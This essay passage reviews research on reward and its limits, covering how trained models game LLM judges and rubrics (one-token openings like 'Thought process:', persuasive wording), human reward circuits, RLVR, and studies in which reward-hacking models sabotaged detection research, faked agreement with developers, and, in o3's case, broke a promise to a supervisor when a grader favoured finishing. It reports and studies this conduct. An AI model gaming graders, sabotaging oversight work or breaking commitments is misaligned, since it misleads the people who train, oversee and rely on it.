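Goodhart's law applies to learned judges too. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises early work in which Gao and colleagues trained against one reward model and measured quality with a second, "gold" reward model. Beyond a certain point, further training lowered the gold score.

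Some later failures were much cruder. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a judge compared each of a model's answers with a correct one during training. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and it began writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge often marked correct. On one set of questions, that judge accepted "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4.

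Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 empty openings, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data. The new judge rejected nearly all such tricks, including ones it hadn't been trained on, and still agreed closely with people about ordinary answers. So developers can fix a weakness like this once they know about it. Persuasive language is harder to separate from good writing than an empty opening is. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that it raised the scores all 14 tested judges gave to wrong maths solutions, by up to 4.2% for even the most resistant judge.

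Millidge suggests that gaming may limit how dangerous an agent becomes. He expects an agent that exploits errors in its reward model to act incoherently rather than competently pursue an alien goal. The model that wrote only "Solution" fits this prediction, but in other experiments models kept producing fluent, plausible work.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger models to check the criteria for which the judge had just started giving credit. With the weak judge, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The rejected credit often went to answers that satisfied only one part of a two-part criterion, or that were on the right topic but never made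 the required claim.

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. When the three models used the rubrics, they preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions. When they judged overall quality without rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

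The rubrics may explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can easily list facts that a good answer should mention, but can't list every way an answer might mislead. The evidence is limited because the final judges were also language models and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once.

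It is hard to be sure that a model is gaming its judge when nobody knows an answer's true quality. To address this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias by adding 0.5 to the ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight experiments, the biased score kept rising while the ordinary score fell or stopped improving. On a health test, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bias towards self-praise.

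The model found some biases much sooner than others. In one set of tasks, it began exploiting a bias towards certain words at step 116, but one towards self-praise only at step 478. The favoured words already appeared slightly more often in good answers, so training on the real task reinforced them too, whereas self-praise was more common in bad answers. Models may therefore first exploit the biases that favour features more common in good answers than in bad ones.

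A judge that is always too generous doesn't necessarily cause gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores equally, so it can't explain why one judge's scores rise while a stronger judge's fall. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a judge regraded the answers and gave them no credit for merely claiming to be correct.

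Developers have several partial remedies. They can hide a random part of the rubric at each step, as *Rubric Dropout* proposes, so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list. They can also stop training early. To choose when to stop without using a stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when given the rubric. With the weak judge, this resemblance stopped improving at about the same time as the answers' real quality, while the judge's scores kept rising.

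Human judges have similar weaknesses. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes language models rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs. After training, they made things up more than four times as often. The listeners in such experiments can be simulated, but a model rewarded for a person's approval has the same incentive to mislead that person.

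Several of these judges were much larger than the models they graded, an advantage that the judge of a superhuman agent might lack. Wang and colleagues' judge had 27 billion parameters and graded a model with 4 billion, and Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge had 120 billion and graded a model with 7 billion. Millidge himself warns that an agent optimising directly against a much less powerful reward model could find that model's errors. Developers could keep improving the judge along with the agent, but a better judge would still miss whatever its instructions left out.

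## What the human brain shows

Both sides cite people as evidence. A newborn has no views about honesty or justice, yet most newborns grow into adults who care about both, so a fairly small set of built-in rewards may be enough to produce good goals. But adults also use contraceptives, refuse drugs that they expect to enjoy, and want very different things from one another, so rewards may determine much less than a designer would like. Byrnes makes both points. He thinks the brain runs a form of model-based actor-critic learning that nobody has yet reproduced in a machine, which would make people the closest existing examples of the agents he worries about.

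The comparison is worth making only if the brain does learn from something like reward.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

The main evidence comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes recordings from monkeys in the 1990s in which 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons fired in a pattern very like the error term in the rule for learning a value function, r + γV(s′) − V(s).

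Suppose a light comes on and a monkey then gets a drop of juice. The juice counts as a reward of 1, and γ is close to 1. At first the monkey does not value the light, so the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fire a burst. After many repetitions, the monkey values the light at about 1. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and no burst. The light produces the burst, because it comes without warning and raises the value of the monkey's situation from 0 to 1. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the neurons stop firing when the juice should have come.

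Individual neurons are less consistent than this. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) describes 44 dopamine neurons in rats whose rewards changed in timing or number without warning. Only 13 neurons changed their firing significantly when an unexpected reward arrived, and only 7 did when an expected reward failed to arrive. As a group, though, the neurons' firing shifted in the predicted direction, and the effect faded as the rats learned the new pattern.

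A signal that looks like an error might play no part in learning. According to *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, the evidence was almost entirely correlational until researchers could switch dopamine neurons on and off with light (optogenetics). In one such experiment, monkeys received juice after each of two visual cues, but researchers also activated the monkeys' dopamine neurons after one of the cues. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that the monkeys came to prefer the cue paired with stimulation within 20 to 25 repetitions.

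Neuroscientists disagree about what the brain learns from the dopamine signal. If dopamine carried the error of a model-free algorithm, a burst of it should make an animal value whatever came just before. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) tested this in three experiments by activating rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned which events follow which. The rats learned what each cue predicted, whether or not that was a reward, but the earlier cues didn't become valuable to them. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) also found that dopamine is critical for learning about events that bring no reward. These results suggest that dopamine helps to train the brain's model of the world as well as its estimates of value.

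Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) point out in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* that some of the equation's predictions don't match experiments. Earlier versions of the theory also assumed that the brain has a ready-made timer for every stimulus it might meet. Cone and colleagues propose that it learns to represent time instead.

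Whether the brain maximises a sum of rewards is a separate question. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, argues that dopamine pushes animals towards maximising reward. A reward that is better than expected raises the animal's expectations, so the next reward must be better still to produce the same burst of dopamine. A neuroscientist friend of Byrnes's dislikes the term "reinforcement learning" for the brain, partly because it implies that the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards. Byrnes keeps the term because AI researchers would call the brain's algorithm reinforcement learning if someone published it as code. The comparison with AI needs only the weaker claim that signals inside the brain strengthen some actions and correct the value of some plans, which the experiments support well.

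### Salt and the innate drives

If reward is a signal inside the brain, some part of the brain has to compute it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) describes how rats responded to a very salty solution. Normally they soon stopped licking it, and their dopamine neurons fired below their usual rate. After the researchers used a drug to deplete the rats' sodium, the rats licked the solution vigorously, and the neurons fired more strongly than they had for sugar. The rats' brains scored the same solution differently because their bodies needed the salt.

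The change also affects how the animal responds to cues it has learned. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes experiments in which a sound or taste that an animal associates with salt, and has therefore found repulsive, becomes attractive once the animal lacks sodium. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that this happens even in animals that have never lacked sodium before. A model-free agent couldn't do this, because it would have stored a low value for the sound and would have to taste the salt again in its new state before correcting that value. So the brain must combine what it has learned with the body's present needs. Salt may be a special case, since according to the 2019 study, no other food is known to switch between punishment and reward in this way.

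Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part includes the cortex and striatum, and begins life with little useful knowledge. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified largely by genes, including those that make pain bad and make food good when we are hungry. Byrnes calls these circuits innate drives, and together they make up the brain's reward function.

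Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who used to work at DeepMind, defends this division in the magazine Asterisk. He cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Evolution would need many specialised cell types there if it had to build the teacher in detail, and far fewer in a cortex that only has to learn. He also cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

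### How simple the human reward function is

Marblestone and Byrnes agree on the two parts but differ over what the steering part contributes to intelligence. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025), Marblestone told Dwarkesh Patel that AI researchers have neglected what the brain trains itself to do, and that they like mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next word. His "personal hunch" is that evolution produced something more like "a lot of Python code", with different objectives for different brain areas at different ages. On this view, the code serves as a curriculum and helps explain how people learn so much from so little data.

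Silver and colleagues imagined a squirrel whose only reward was a full stomach. Marblestone thinks that real animals could not learn fast enough from that reward alone. Rewards for survival or reproduction would work even less well, because an animal would find out that it had failed only after it had died or missed its chance to reproduce. He thinks evolution supplied intermediate rewards for play, exploration, and attention to faces and voices, and perhaps, in beavers, for picking up sticks.

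Songbirds offer some of the best evidence that such rewards can be too intricate to describe well with a single number. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorised version. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal, and the bird performs the song as it has learned it. A single number would also describe a fruit fly's rewards poorly, because the fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different compartment of its learning centre.

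Byrnes doesn't think the reward function explains human ability. He guesses that the human reward function would take dozens to hundreds of lines of pseudocode, and that the part behind morality is not especially complicated. He estimates that an adult's preferences contain millions of bits of information or more. Three hundred lines of 40 characters each hold at most about 100,000 bits, so if he is right, most of the detail in what people want comes from experience.

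The two views conflict less than they seem to, because many of Marblestone's objectives concern what a brain area should learn to predict, and Byrnes wouldn't count those as reward. The mouse evidence doesn't settle the matter. Some of those cell types may have nothing to do with reward, since the hypothalamus and brainstem also run reflexes and regulate the body. Both men are estimating the length of the human reward function, which nobody has written out.

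Even on Byrnes's estimate, the brain's reward function is more complex than a few lines of code or one measured quantity. It has dozens of terms and its own sensors, including a primitive visual system that detects faces and threats. It also changes with age, since puberty strengthens the sex drive. The human example shows that a short reward function can lead to rich values, but anyone who wants to reward profit or exam results would need evidence that a single measured quantity can too.

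### Learning to drive

People learn some skills quickly. According to Byrnes, a person learns to drive with minimal instruction and about 30 hours of practice, while the AI industry spent 15 years and $5 billion on the same problem. The human reward function is not necessarily the reason for this difference.

Commenters on his essay thought the comparison leaves out most of the learning. A learner driver has spent well over a decade moving around and watching other people drive, using eyes and muscles that evolution had refined for much longer. Engineers and lawmakers have also spent more than a century adapting cars, signs and rules to human senses and habits, and many millions of people died on the roads in that time. In the first decades of motoring, experienced adults regularly did things that would now force a self-driving project to redesign its system.

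One commenter separated these causes by imagining people who each lack just one advantage. A blind person has much the same reward function as a sighted person but can't learn to drive safely on today's roads. An immigrant who speaks neither English nor Welsh can't pass the British theory test because of a language policy rather than any fault in the brain. Byrnes replied that he had never meant to say people are faster because they have better reward functions. He thinks there are other reasons why people can do things that current AI can't, such as founding and running a company.

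So we can learn very little about reward from the 30 hours. Marblestone could still answer that reward shaped what the learner did in the years beforehand, because a child who enjoys play and exploration collects better experience than one who doesn't. To measure how much this helps, researchers would have to raise the same learner with and without those rewards, which they can do with machines but not with children.

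### Whether reward fixes what people want

Many people refuse to try a drug because they expect to enjoy it too much. *Reward Function Design* treats this as goal misgeneralization in humans. The reward function would score the drug highly, but the person's value function rates the plan of taking it as bad, so they never take it and never receive the reward that would change their mind. In Byrnes's terms, some people with addictions also edit their reward function to agree with their value function. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect.

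We admire people who rewrite their own reward function because we share their point of view. A machine's designer, however, wrote the reward function and would find that the machine had changed it.

People who refuse a drug because they fear addiction may still be motivated by reward, since that fear has to come from somewhere, perhaps from watching a relative suffer or from the thought of losing friends' respect. A commenter asked Byrnes about a captured revolutionary who dies under torture instead of giving up a secret. Byrnes answered that pain pushes such a person to talk while the wish for admiration pushes them to stay silent, and that "the social rewards are real rewards too". This is plausible, but almost any choice could be explained this way afterwards. The salt experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the drive and could predict how behaviour would change.

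Animals that can trigger the reward signal directly behave very differently from a person who cautiously avoids drugs. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) traces this research to a 1954 paper, which found that electrical stimulation of several brain regions made animals repeat whatever had produced it. Later research showed that blocking dopamine weakens the effect. Mice also learn to press a lever that activates their own dopamine neurons through optogenetics, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that some of them keep pressing even when each press also shocks their feet.

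Turner's argument about the trash robot is consistent with both results because it covers only agents that can foresee what the reward button would do to them, and a mouse can't foresee addiction. People can foresee it but become addicted too, so foresight offers only partial protection.

Comparisons with evolution often confuse two gaps. The first is between evolution's criterion and the brain's reward function. Evolution favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but no brain is rewarded for the number of copies. Brains are rewarded for things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex and sweet food. A couple using contraception gets the reward without the descendants. By evolution's criterion, this is specification gaming, because the reward function failed to express that criterion once technology had changed the world. The person who avoids drugs illustrates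 the second gap, between the reward function and what the person has come to want.

Contraception is good evidence that a proxy can fail in a new environment, no matter how long the process that selected it took. It isn't evidence that agents fail to adopt the goals they are rewarded for, since a couple using contraception may want exactly what their reward function scores highly. The comparison is also limited as a forecast, because a designer, unlike evolution, can at least try to think ahead.

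Adults who started with similar drives end up with very different values. Byrnes traces much of this to the wish for approval. Thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. The same drive can lead people to value honesty or ruthlessness, neat clothes or scruffy ones, depending on whom they admire. Based on heritability research, Byrnes also thinks that adults within a culture differ mainly because their drives differ in strength. Even so, identical twins don't turn out the same. A designer who copied the human reward function perfectly would still not know which values the machine would end up with.

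### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes is mainly interested in how a reward function that contains no information about the modern world can make people care about one another. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed at the thought that the AI researcher Yann LeCun might hear him describe LeCun's ideas badly. Human genes evolved before podcasts or AI researchers existed, so they can't contain a rule about them.

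*Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes an answer, which the fear of spiders illustrates. The brainstem has a crude detector for small, dark things that scuttle, and when it fires, we flinch. Other circuits learn to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing just beforehand. They soon learn that the idea of a spider predicts it, and can then trigger the reaction themselves. That is why the words "there's a spider on your back" are frightening, even though no innate detector responds to the sentence.

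The brainstem has detectors for other people's faces, voices and touch. Byrnes thinks that when one fires, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is likely to belong to the other person. If Zoe looks stressed, the idea of stress becomes active, and circuits that learned to recognise our own stress respond to hers. This lets the steering part register how Zoe seems to feel without any other information about her.

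A simple formula captures the last step:

reward = a × f × p

Here p is how pleased or distressed the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how important the encounter feels. Suppose a friend is in pain, with p at −0.8, f at 0.5 and a at 1. The reward is −0.4, so we want the pain to stop. If the sufferer is an enemy, with f at −0.5, the reward is +0.4, and we feel spite. If the sufferer is a friend but the encounter feels unimportant, with a at 0.1, the reward is only −0.04. The formula fits on one line, but p depends on what we have learned about how people show their feelings.

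*Social drives 1* calls the results sympathy reward and approval reward. Sympathy reward is the pleasure we take in a friend's pleasure and the distress we feel at a friend's distress. Approval reward is the pleasure of having friends, or people we admire, feel good about us. Byrnes thinks the same circuit produces both. It fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact or calls our name, and that person is usually thinking about us at the time. We therefore learn to want other people to be happy with us as well as happy in general.

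A thought alone can trigger either reward. If we realise that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment, we feel good at once, though nothing outside us has changed. So these rewards are not behaviourist in Byrnes's sense. If the brain kept correcting its sense of compassion whenever betraying an absent friend did us no harm, we would gradually learn that such betrayals are fine. To explain why we don't, Byrnes suggests that the predictor of "a person is here" updates only when a real person is present. At other times the brain still uses the predictor but sets its learning rate, the η of the earlier update rule, to zero.

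People can get approval reward by imagining approval. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he thinks this is what pride is. The same mechanism would help explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching. The thought of breaking a norm is unpleasant because it resembles past occasions when somebody disapproved.

These rewards have loopholes, and people exploit them. The easiest way to stop feeling distress at someone's suffering is to look away. We can also persuade ourselves that sufferers are enemies, or unimportant, or not quite human, or happier than they appear. *Social drives 1* gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever pay attention to suffering. His answers include approval reward, since compassion is admirable, and the anxiety that draws our attention back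 to what upsets us. So even the human reward function, which he hopes to learn from, doesn't work through sympathy alone.

### How good the evidence is

Byrnes is most confident about the innate detectors and the circuits that learn to predict them, and much less confident about the circuit for compassion and spite. He hasn't identified the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. Rats do help one another. In one experiment they chose the arm of a T-shaped maze that benefited another rat, and in another they freed trapped rats, but only ones they felt friendly towards. He points out that a simpler mechanism could explain this, such as happy rats squeaking in a way that other rats find rewarding. Marblestone, who is enthusiastic about the theory, calls it "very speculative" and, in Asterisk, "far from validated in its details".

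A commenter on *Social drives 1* raised cases that seemed not to fit the theory, such as envy of a friend's prize, pity for a wounded enemy, and guilt over something nobody will ever discover. Byrnes replied to each, suggesting, for instance, that we can switch between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend within a second or two. The commenter found the replies sensible but felt that Byrnes was adding parts to the theory as he went. The commenter also proposed experiments, but Byrnes doubted that they would settle much, because the theory could explain opposite results. If stage fright rose with how often speakers looked at the audience's eyes, he could say that eye contact causes fright, and if it fell, he could say that frightened speakers look away. He would prefer to trace the circuits themselves, in rodents or by equivalent methods.

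The University of Southern California's Dornsife College reports that participants in an experiment there came to care more about someone after researchers linked that person's happiness to rewards for the participants. The effect was small but lasted after the rewards stopped. Ordinary reward can apparently extend people's concern to someone new, which bears on whether caring needs a special brain circuit. But the participants already had social instincts, so the study can't show whether an agent without them would learn to care about the other person or only to use that person's mood as a clue to coming rewards.

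### Psychopathy as a test

A better test would compare people who learn equally well but have different social drives. Comparing people with psychopathy (Byrnes usually calls it sociopathy) to everyone else comes close. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* puts the share of people with innate social drives at over 95%. The rest may understand other people well without caring about them. Byrnes says that psychologists who tried to teach such patients to care taught them to fake it better instead.

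He suspects that the typical psychopath has unusually low physiological arousal, which corresponds to a small a in the formula above. If a is 0.05, a friend's pain of −0.8 gives a reward of only −0.02. The formula doesn't cover the person's own hunger and pain, so these remain as strong as ever. The result would be someone with ordinary appetites and intelligence who feels almost no sympathy and little need for approval.

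Psychopathy suggests that many short reward functions would fail to produce human values. If Byrnes is right about its cause, weakening one quantity is enough to remove most of a person's kindness while leaving their ability intact. This is evidence against an optimistic argument from some commenters, who reason that if a short reward function was enough to produce human values, evolution probably didn't need to be very precise, and many other short functions should work too.

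These people may differ from others in upbringing or in how they learn from punishment, as well as in their drives, so the test doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the drives. Byrnes also thinks that a large group of those with the diagnosis have something closer to an anger disorder. He also has to explain why compassion and the wish for admiration vary somewhat independently if one circuit produces both. He suggests that it depends on which situations trigger the circuit. Someone who reacts to eye contact but hardly notices a stranger across the room would mostly learn to want admiration.

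### Kindness and power

Humans show that an agent can be highly capable and still care about others for their own sake. Anyone who claims that a learning agent must end up ruthless has to account for this. But the human example doesn't tell us how to build such an agent, because nobody knows how the relevant part of the human reward function works.

People are also poor evidence about an agent far more capable than everyone around it, because even dictators need soldiers and cooks, and can't copy themselves or redesign their own brains. The closest evidence comes from people with a lot of power over others, and Byrnes doesn't find it reassuring. Approval reward gives powerful people a reason to surround themselves with flatterers, whose praise is pleasant and easy to get. It also makes subordinates want to please their leaders, who then hear less honest criticism when they most need it.

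In the formula, both rewards shrink as other people come to seem less important, and a machine that no longer needed anything from us might treat us as very unimportant. A designer could instead fix *a* at a high value, regardless of the stakes, and keep *f* positive for everyone. No human brain works that way, so we couldn't predict what such a machine would do by studying people.

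## What language models show

Developers can save a language model at every stage of its training, retrain copies with different rewards, and compare the results, none of which they can do with people. Language models also learn in both ways Byrnes distinguishes, first by imitating human text and then from reward, so we can study how much each kind of learning contributes to a model's abilities and goals.

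### What each stage of training adds

In pretraining, a network learns to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text. Its error on a word is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the word that came next. This formula has no term for truth, helpfulness or success at any task. But a network can predict the next line of a proof more easily if it can follow the proof, and what a character will say more easily if it keeps track of what the character wants. A pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of a doctor, a fraudster or a murderous computer from science fiction, and it doesn't favour any of them until the text makes one more likely.

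Developers then narrow this range. They usually begin by training the model on example conversations in which an assistant answers well, which is still imitation. Next they apply RLHF, using a reward model fitted to people's choices. These steps add fairly little knowledge and mainly affect which of the model's many possible characters answers the user.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the kind of simple reward function that Silver and Sutton have in mind. The model gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns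 nothing from that problem.

RLVR therefore depends heavily on pretraining. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, which is enough to learn from. A network that produced random text would practically never succeed. The pebble collector who never happens to register a company has the same problem. Pretraining largely solves it for language models by giving them a rough idea of how people do things.

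### Whether reward adds new abilities

In a footnote to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes cites three papers from 2025 that downplay the role of RLVR, to support his view that language models owe nearly all their abilities to imitation. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more when they had many attempts.

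For example, suppose the original model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training teaches it to rely on the approach that works for A, so it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But in 256 attempts, the original model had a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99% chance of solving B at least once, and the trained model has no chance.

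The other two papers improved models without reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du sampled repeatedly from a pretrained model, favouring answers to which the model assigned a higher overall probability. This nearly matched RLVR on several tests and sometimes beat it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues adjusted a pretrained model's internal activity at selected moments and closed up to 91% of the gap between it and a model trained to reason.

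In 2025, RLVR may mostly have taught models when to use skills they had already learned from text. On long tasks, though, it is hard to distinguish greater reliability from greater ability. If a proof takes 1,000 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

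A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so papers about older models may not stay relevant for long. Højmark and colleagues write that every leading company is scaling up reinforcement learning.

Byrnes replied to the same commenter that he was making only the narrower claim that language models can't imitate the process of learning. He accepts that they have deep and wide knowledge, and he doesn't call them "stochastic parrots". In his example, a model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month well enough to learn a completely different subject that isn't in its training data.

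The commenter answered that this only means today's models are poor imitators. A model trained on much longer stretches of human work might learn to invent things as people do, and pick up their social instincts too. If that worked, Byrnes would be wrong that the only options are harmless imitation and ruthless search.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Byrnes published the essay in February 2026. By the end of November, language models had gone well beyond human writing in mathematics, something he had doubted imitation could ever achieve. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written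 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge guided the approach at first but said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so there was little human guidance to explain the successes.

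Either imitation can produce more ability than Byrnes expected, or reinforcement learning now supplies much more of it. The second explanation is most plausible in mathematics, because a proof checker makes an excellent reward function. It returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and it is very hard to exploit as long as somebody has stated the theorem correctly.

Public information about how companies train their models offers clues on both sides of the question. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the document that Anthropic published with its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and finds no meaningful differences between the document's summary of training and earlier ones, so the summary does little to explain why the model improved.

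OpenAI has published a record of how well its pretrained models predict text they haven't seen. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. So the imitation stage has been improving quickly too, at least at OpenAI.

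The pattern of strengths and weaknesses points the other way. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above its predecessor on tasks with checkable results. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June, it found that the model solved some software tasks no earlier public model had solved, but chose poorly which measures of success to pursue in open-ended research. Mowshowitz quotes an exercise with biologists in which Mythos 5.2 helped a great deal with reviewing literature and analysing data, but was bad at judging whether an idea was new. Training on verifiable rewards would produce this unevenness, since no short program can score a research idea for novelty. But progress is also easier to notice where results can be checked, so the pattern is only suggestive.

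A company could measure the contribution of reward directly by giving copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning and letting them all make thousands of attempts at the same open problems. If the copies with more reinforcement learning solved problems that the others never did, reward would be adding something that repeated sampling couldn't provide.

The proofs show that a language model can go well beyond the human data it was trained on in a field where a simple reward measures exactly what people want, though they don't pass Byrnes's test of inventing whole new sciences in isolation. Such progress makes it more urgent to know what these rewards do to a model's goals.

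### When a model learns to cheat

Coding tasks used for RLVR often have loopholes. For instance, a program might exit early with a code that the testing software counts as success. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it exploits these loopholes. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through extra documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were exploitable.

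The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for research into detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The reward function scored only whether tests passed, so it did not reward sabotage.

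RLHF on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved as an agent with access to tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked much better. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour didn't appear.

A likely explanation is that the model learned from human text in pretraining that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Rewarding forbidden cheating therefore also strengthens the model's tendency to play an untrustworthy character. Permitted cheating does not suggest untrustworthiness, so rewarding it does not have this effect. Højmark and colleagues think instead that the model starts to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

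On either reading, this is some of the best evidence for Turner's view of reward. The two versions of the training had the same reward function and led to the same cheating, but a sentence or two of instructions greatly changed what else the model learned, which inspecting the reward function alone would not have revealed.

The study is weaker evidence about how often this happens in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose exploitable tasks and told the model how to exploit them. Giving the model permission to exploit tasks isn't a complete remedy, as later work has found that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

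### Whose preferences o3 followed

A model that seeks its grader's approval usually behaves just like one whose goal is to do its task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader.

The researchers gave each model the new belief by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and meeting transcripts. These described what a grader rewards but never how an AI responds. The researchers couldn't just state the belief in the prompt, because capable models treat such statements as a trap. One model said it would side with users because graders would reward that.

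Their early experiments instilled one party's preference at a time, and this failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which European law demanded a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. So the final method sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style f and users want the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

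gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when users want f)

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of 0, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps matched whom each model had learned to please. A model that others had trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

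They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, which trained only for ability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership more than earlier versions did. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

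In the most worrying test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but its task then turned out to be impossible without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
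|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early version's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. The late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. It kept the promise when it believed the grader wanted that, even though it also believed that its developers wanted the task finished.

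This doesn't meet Turner's test for proving him wrong, since breaking a promise isn't tampering with the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, to include models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. With either motive, a model may stop behaving well when it isn't being graded.

The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and the public never used these versions of o3. The invented documents might also be biased towards one party in a way the researchers didn't notice. vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3 and found no reward-seeking, so RLVR doesn't always have this effect. Still, o3's reward was mostly simple, and more training on it made the model give more weight to the grader.

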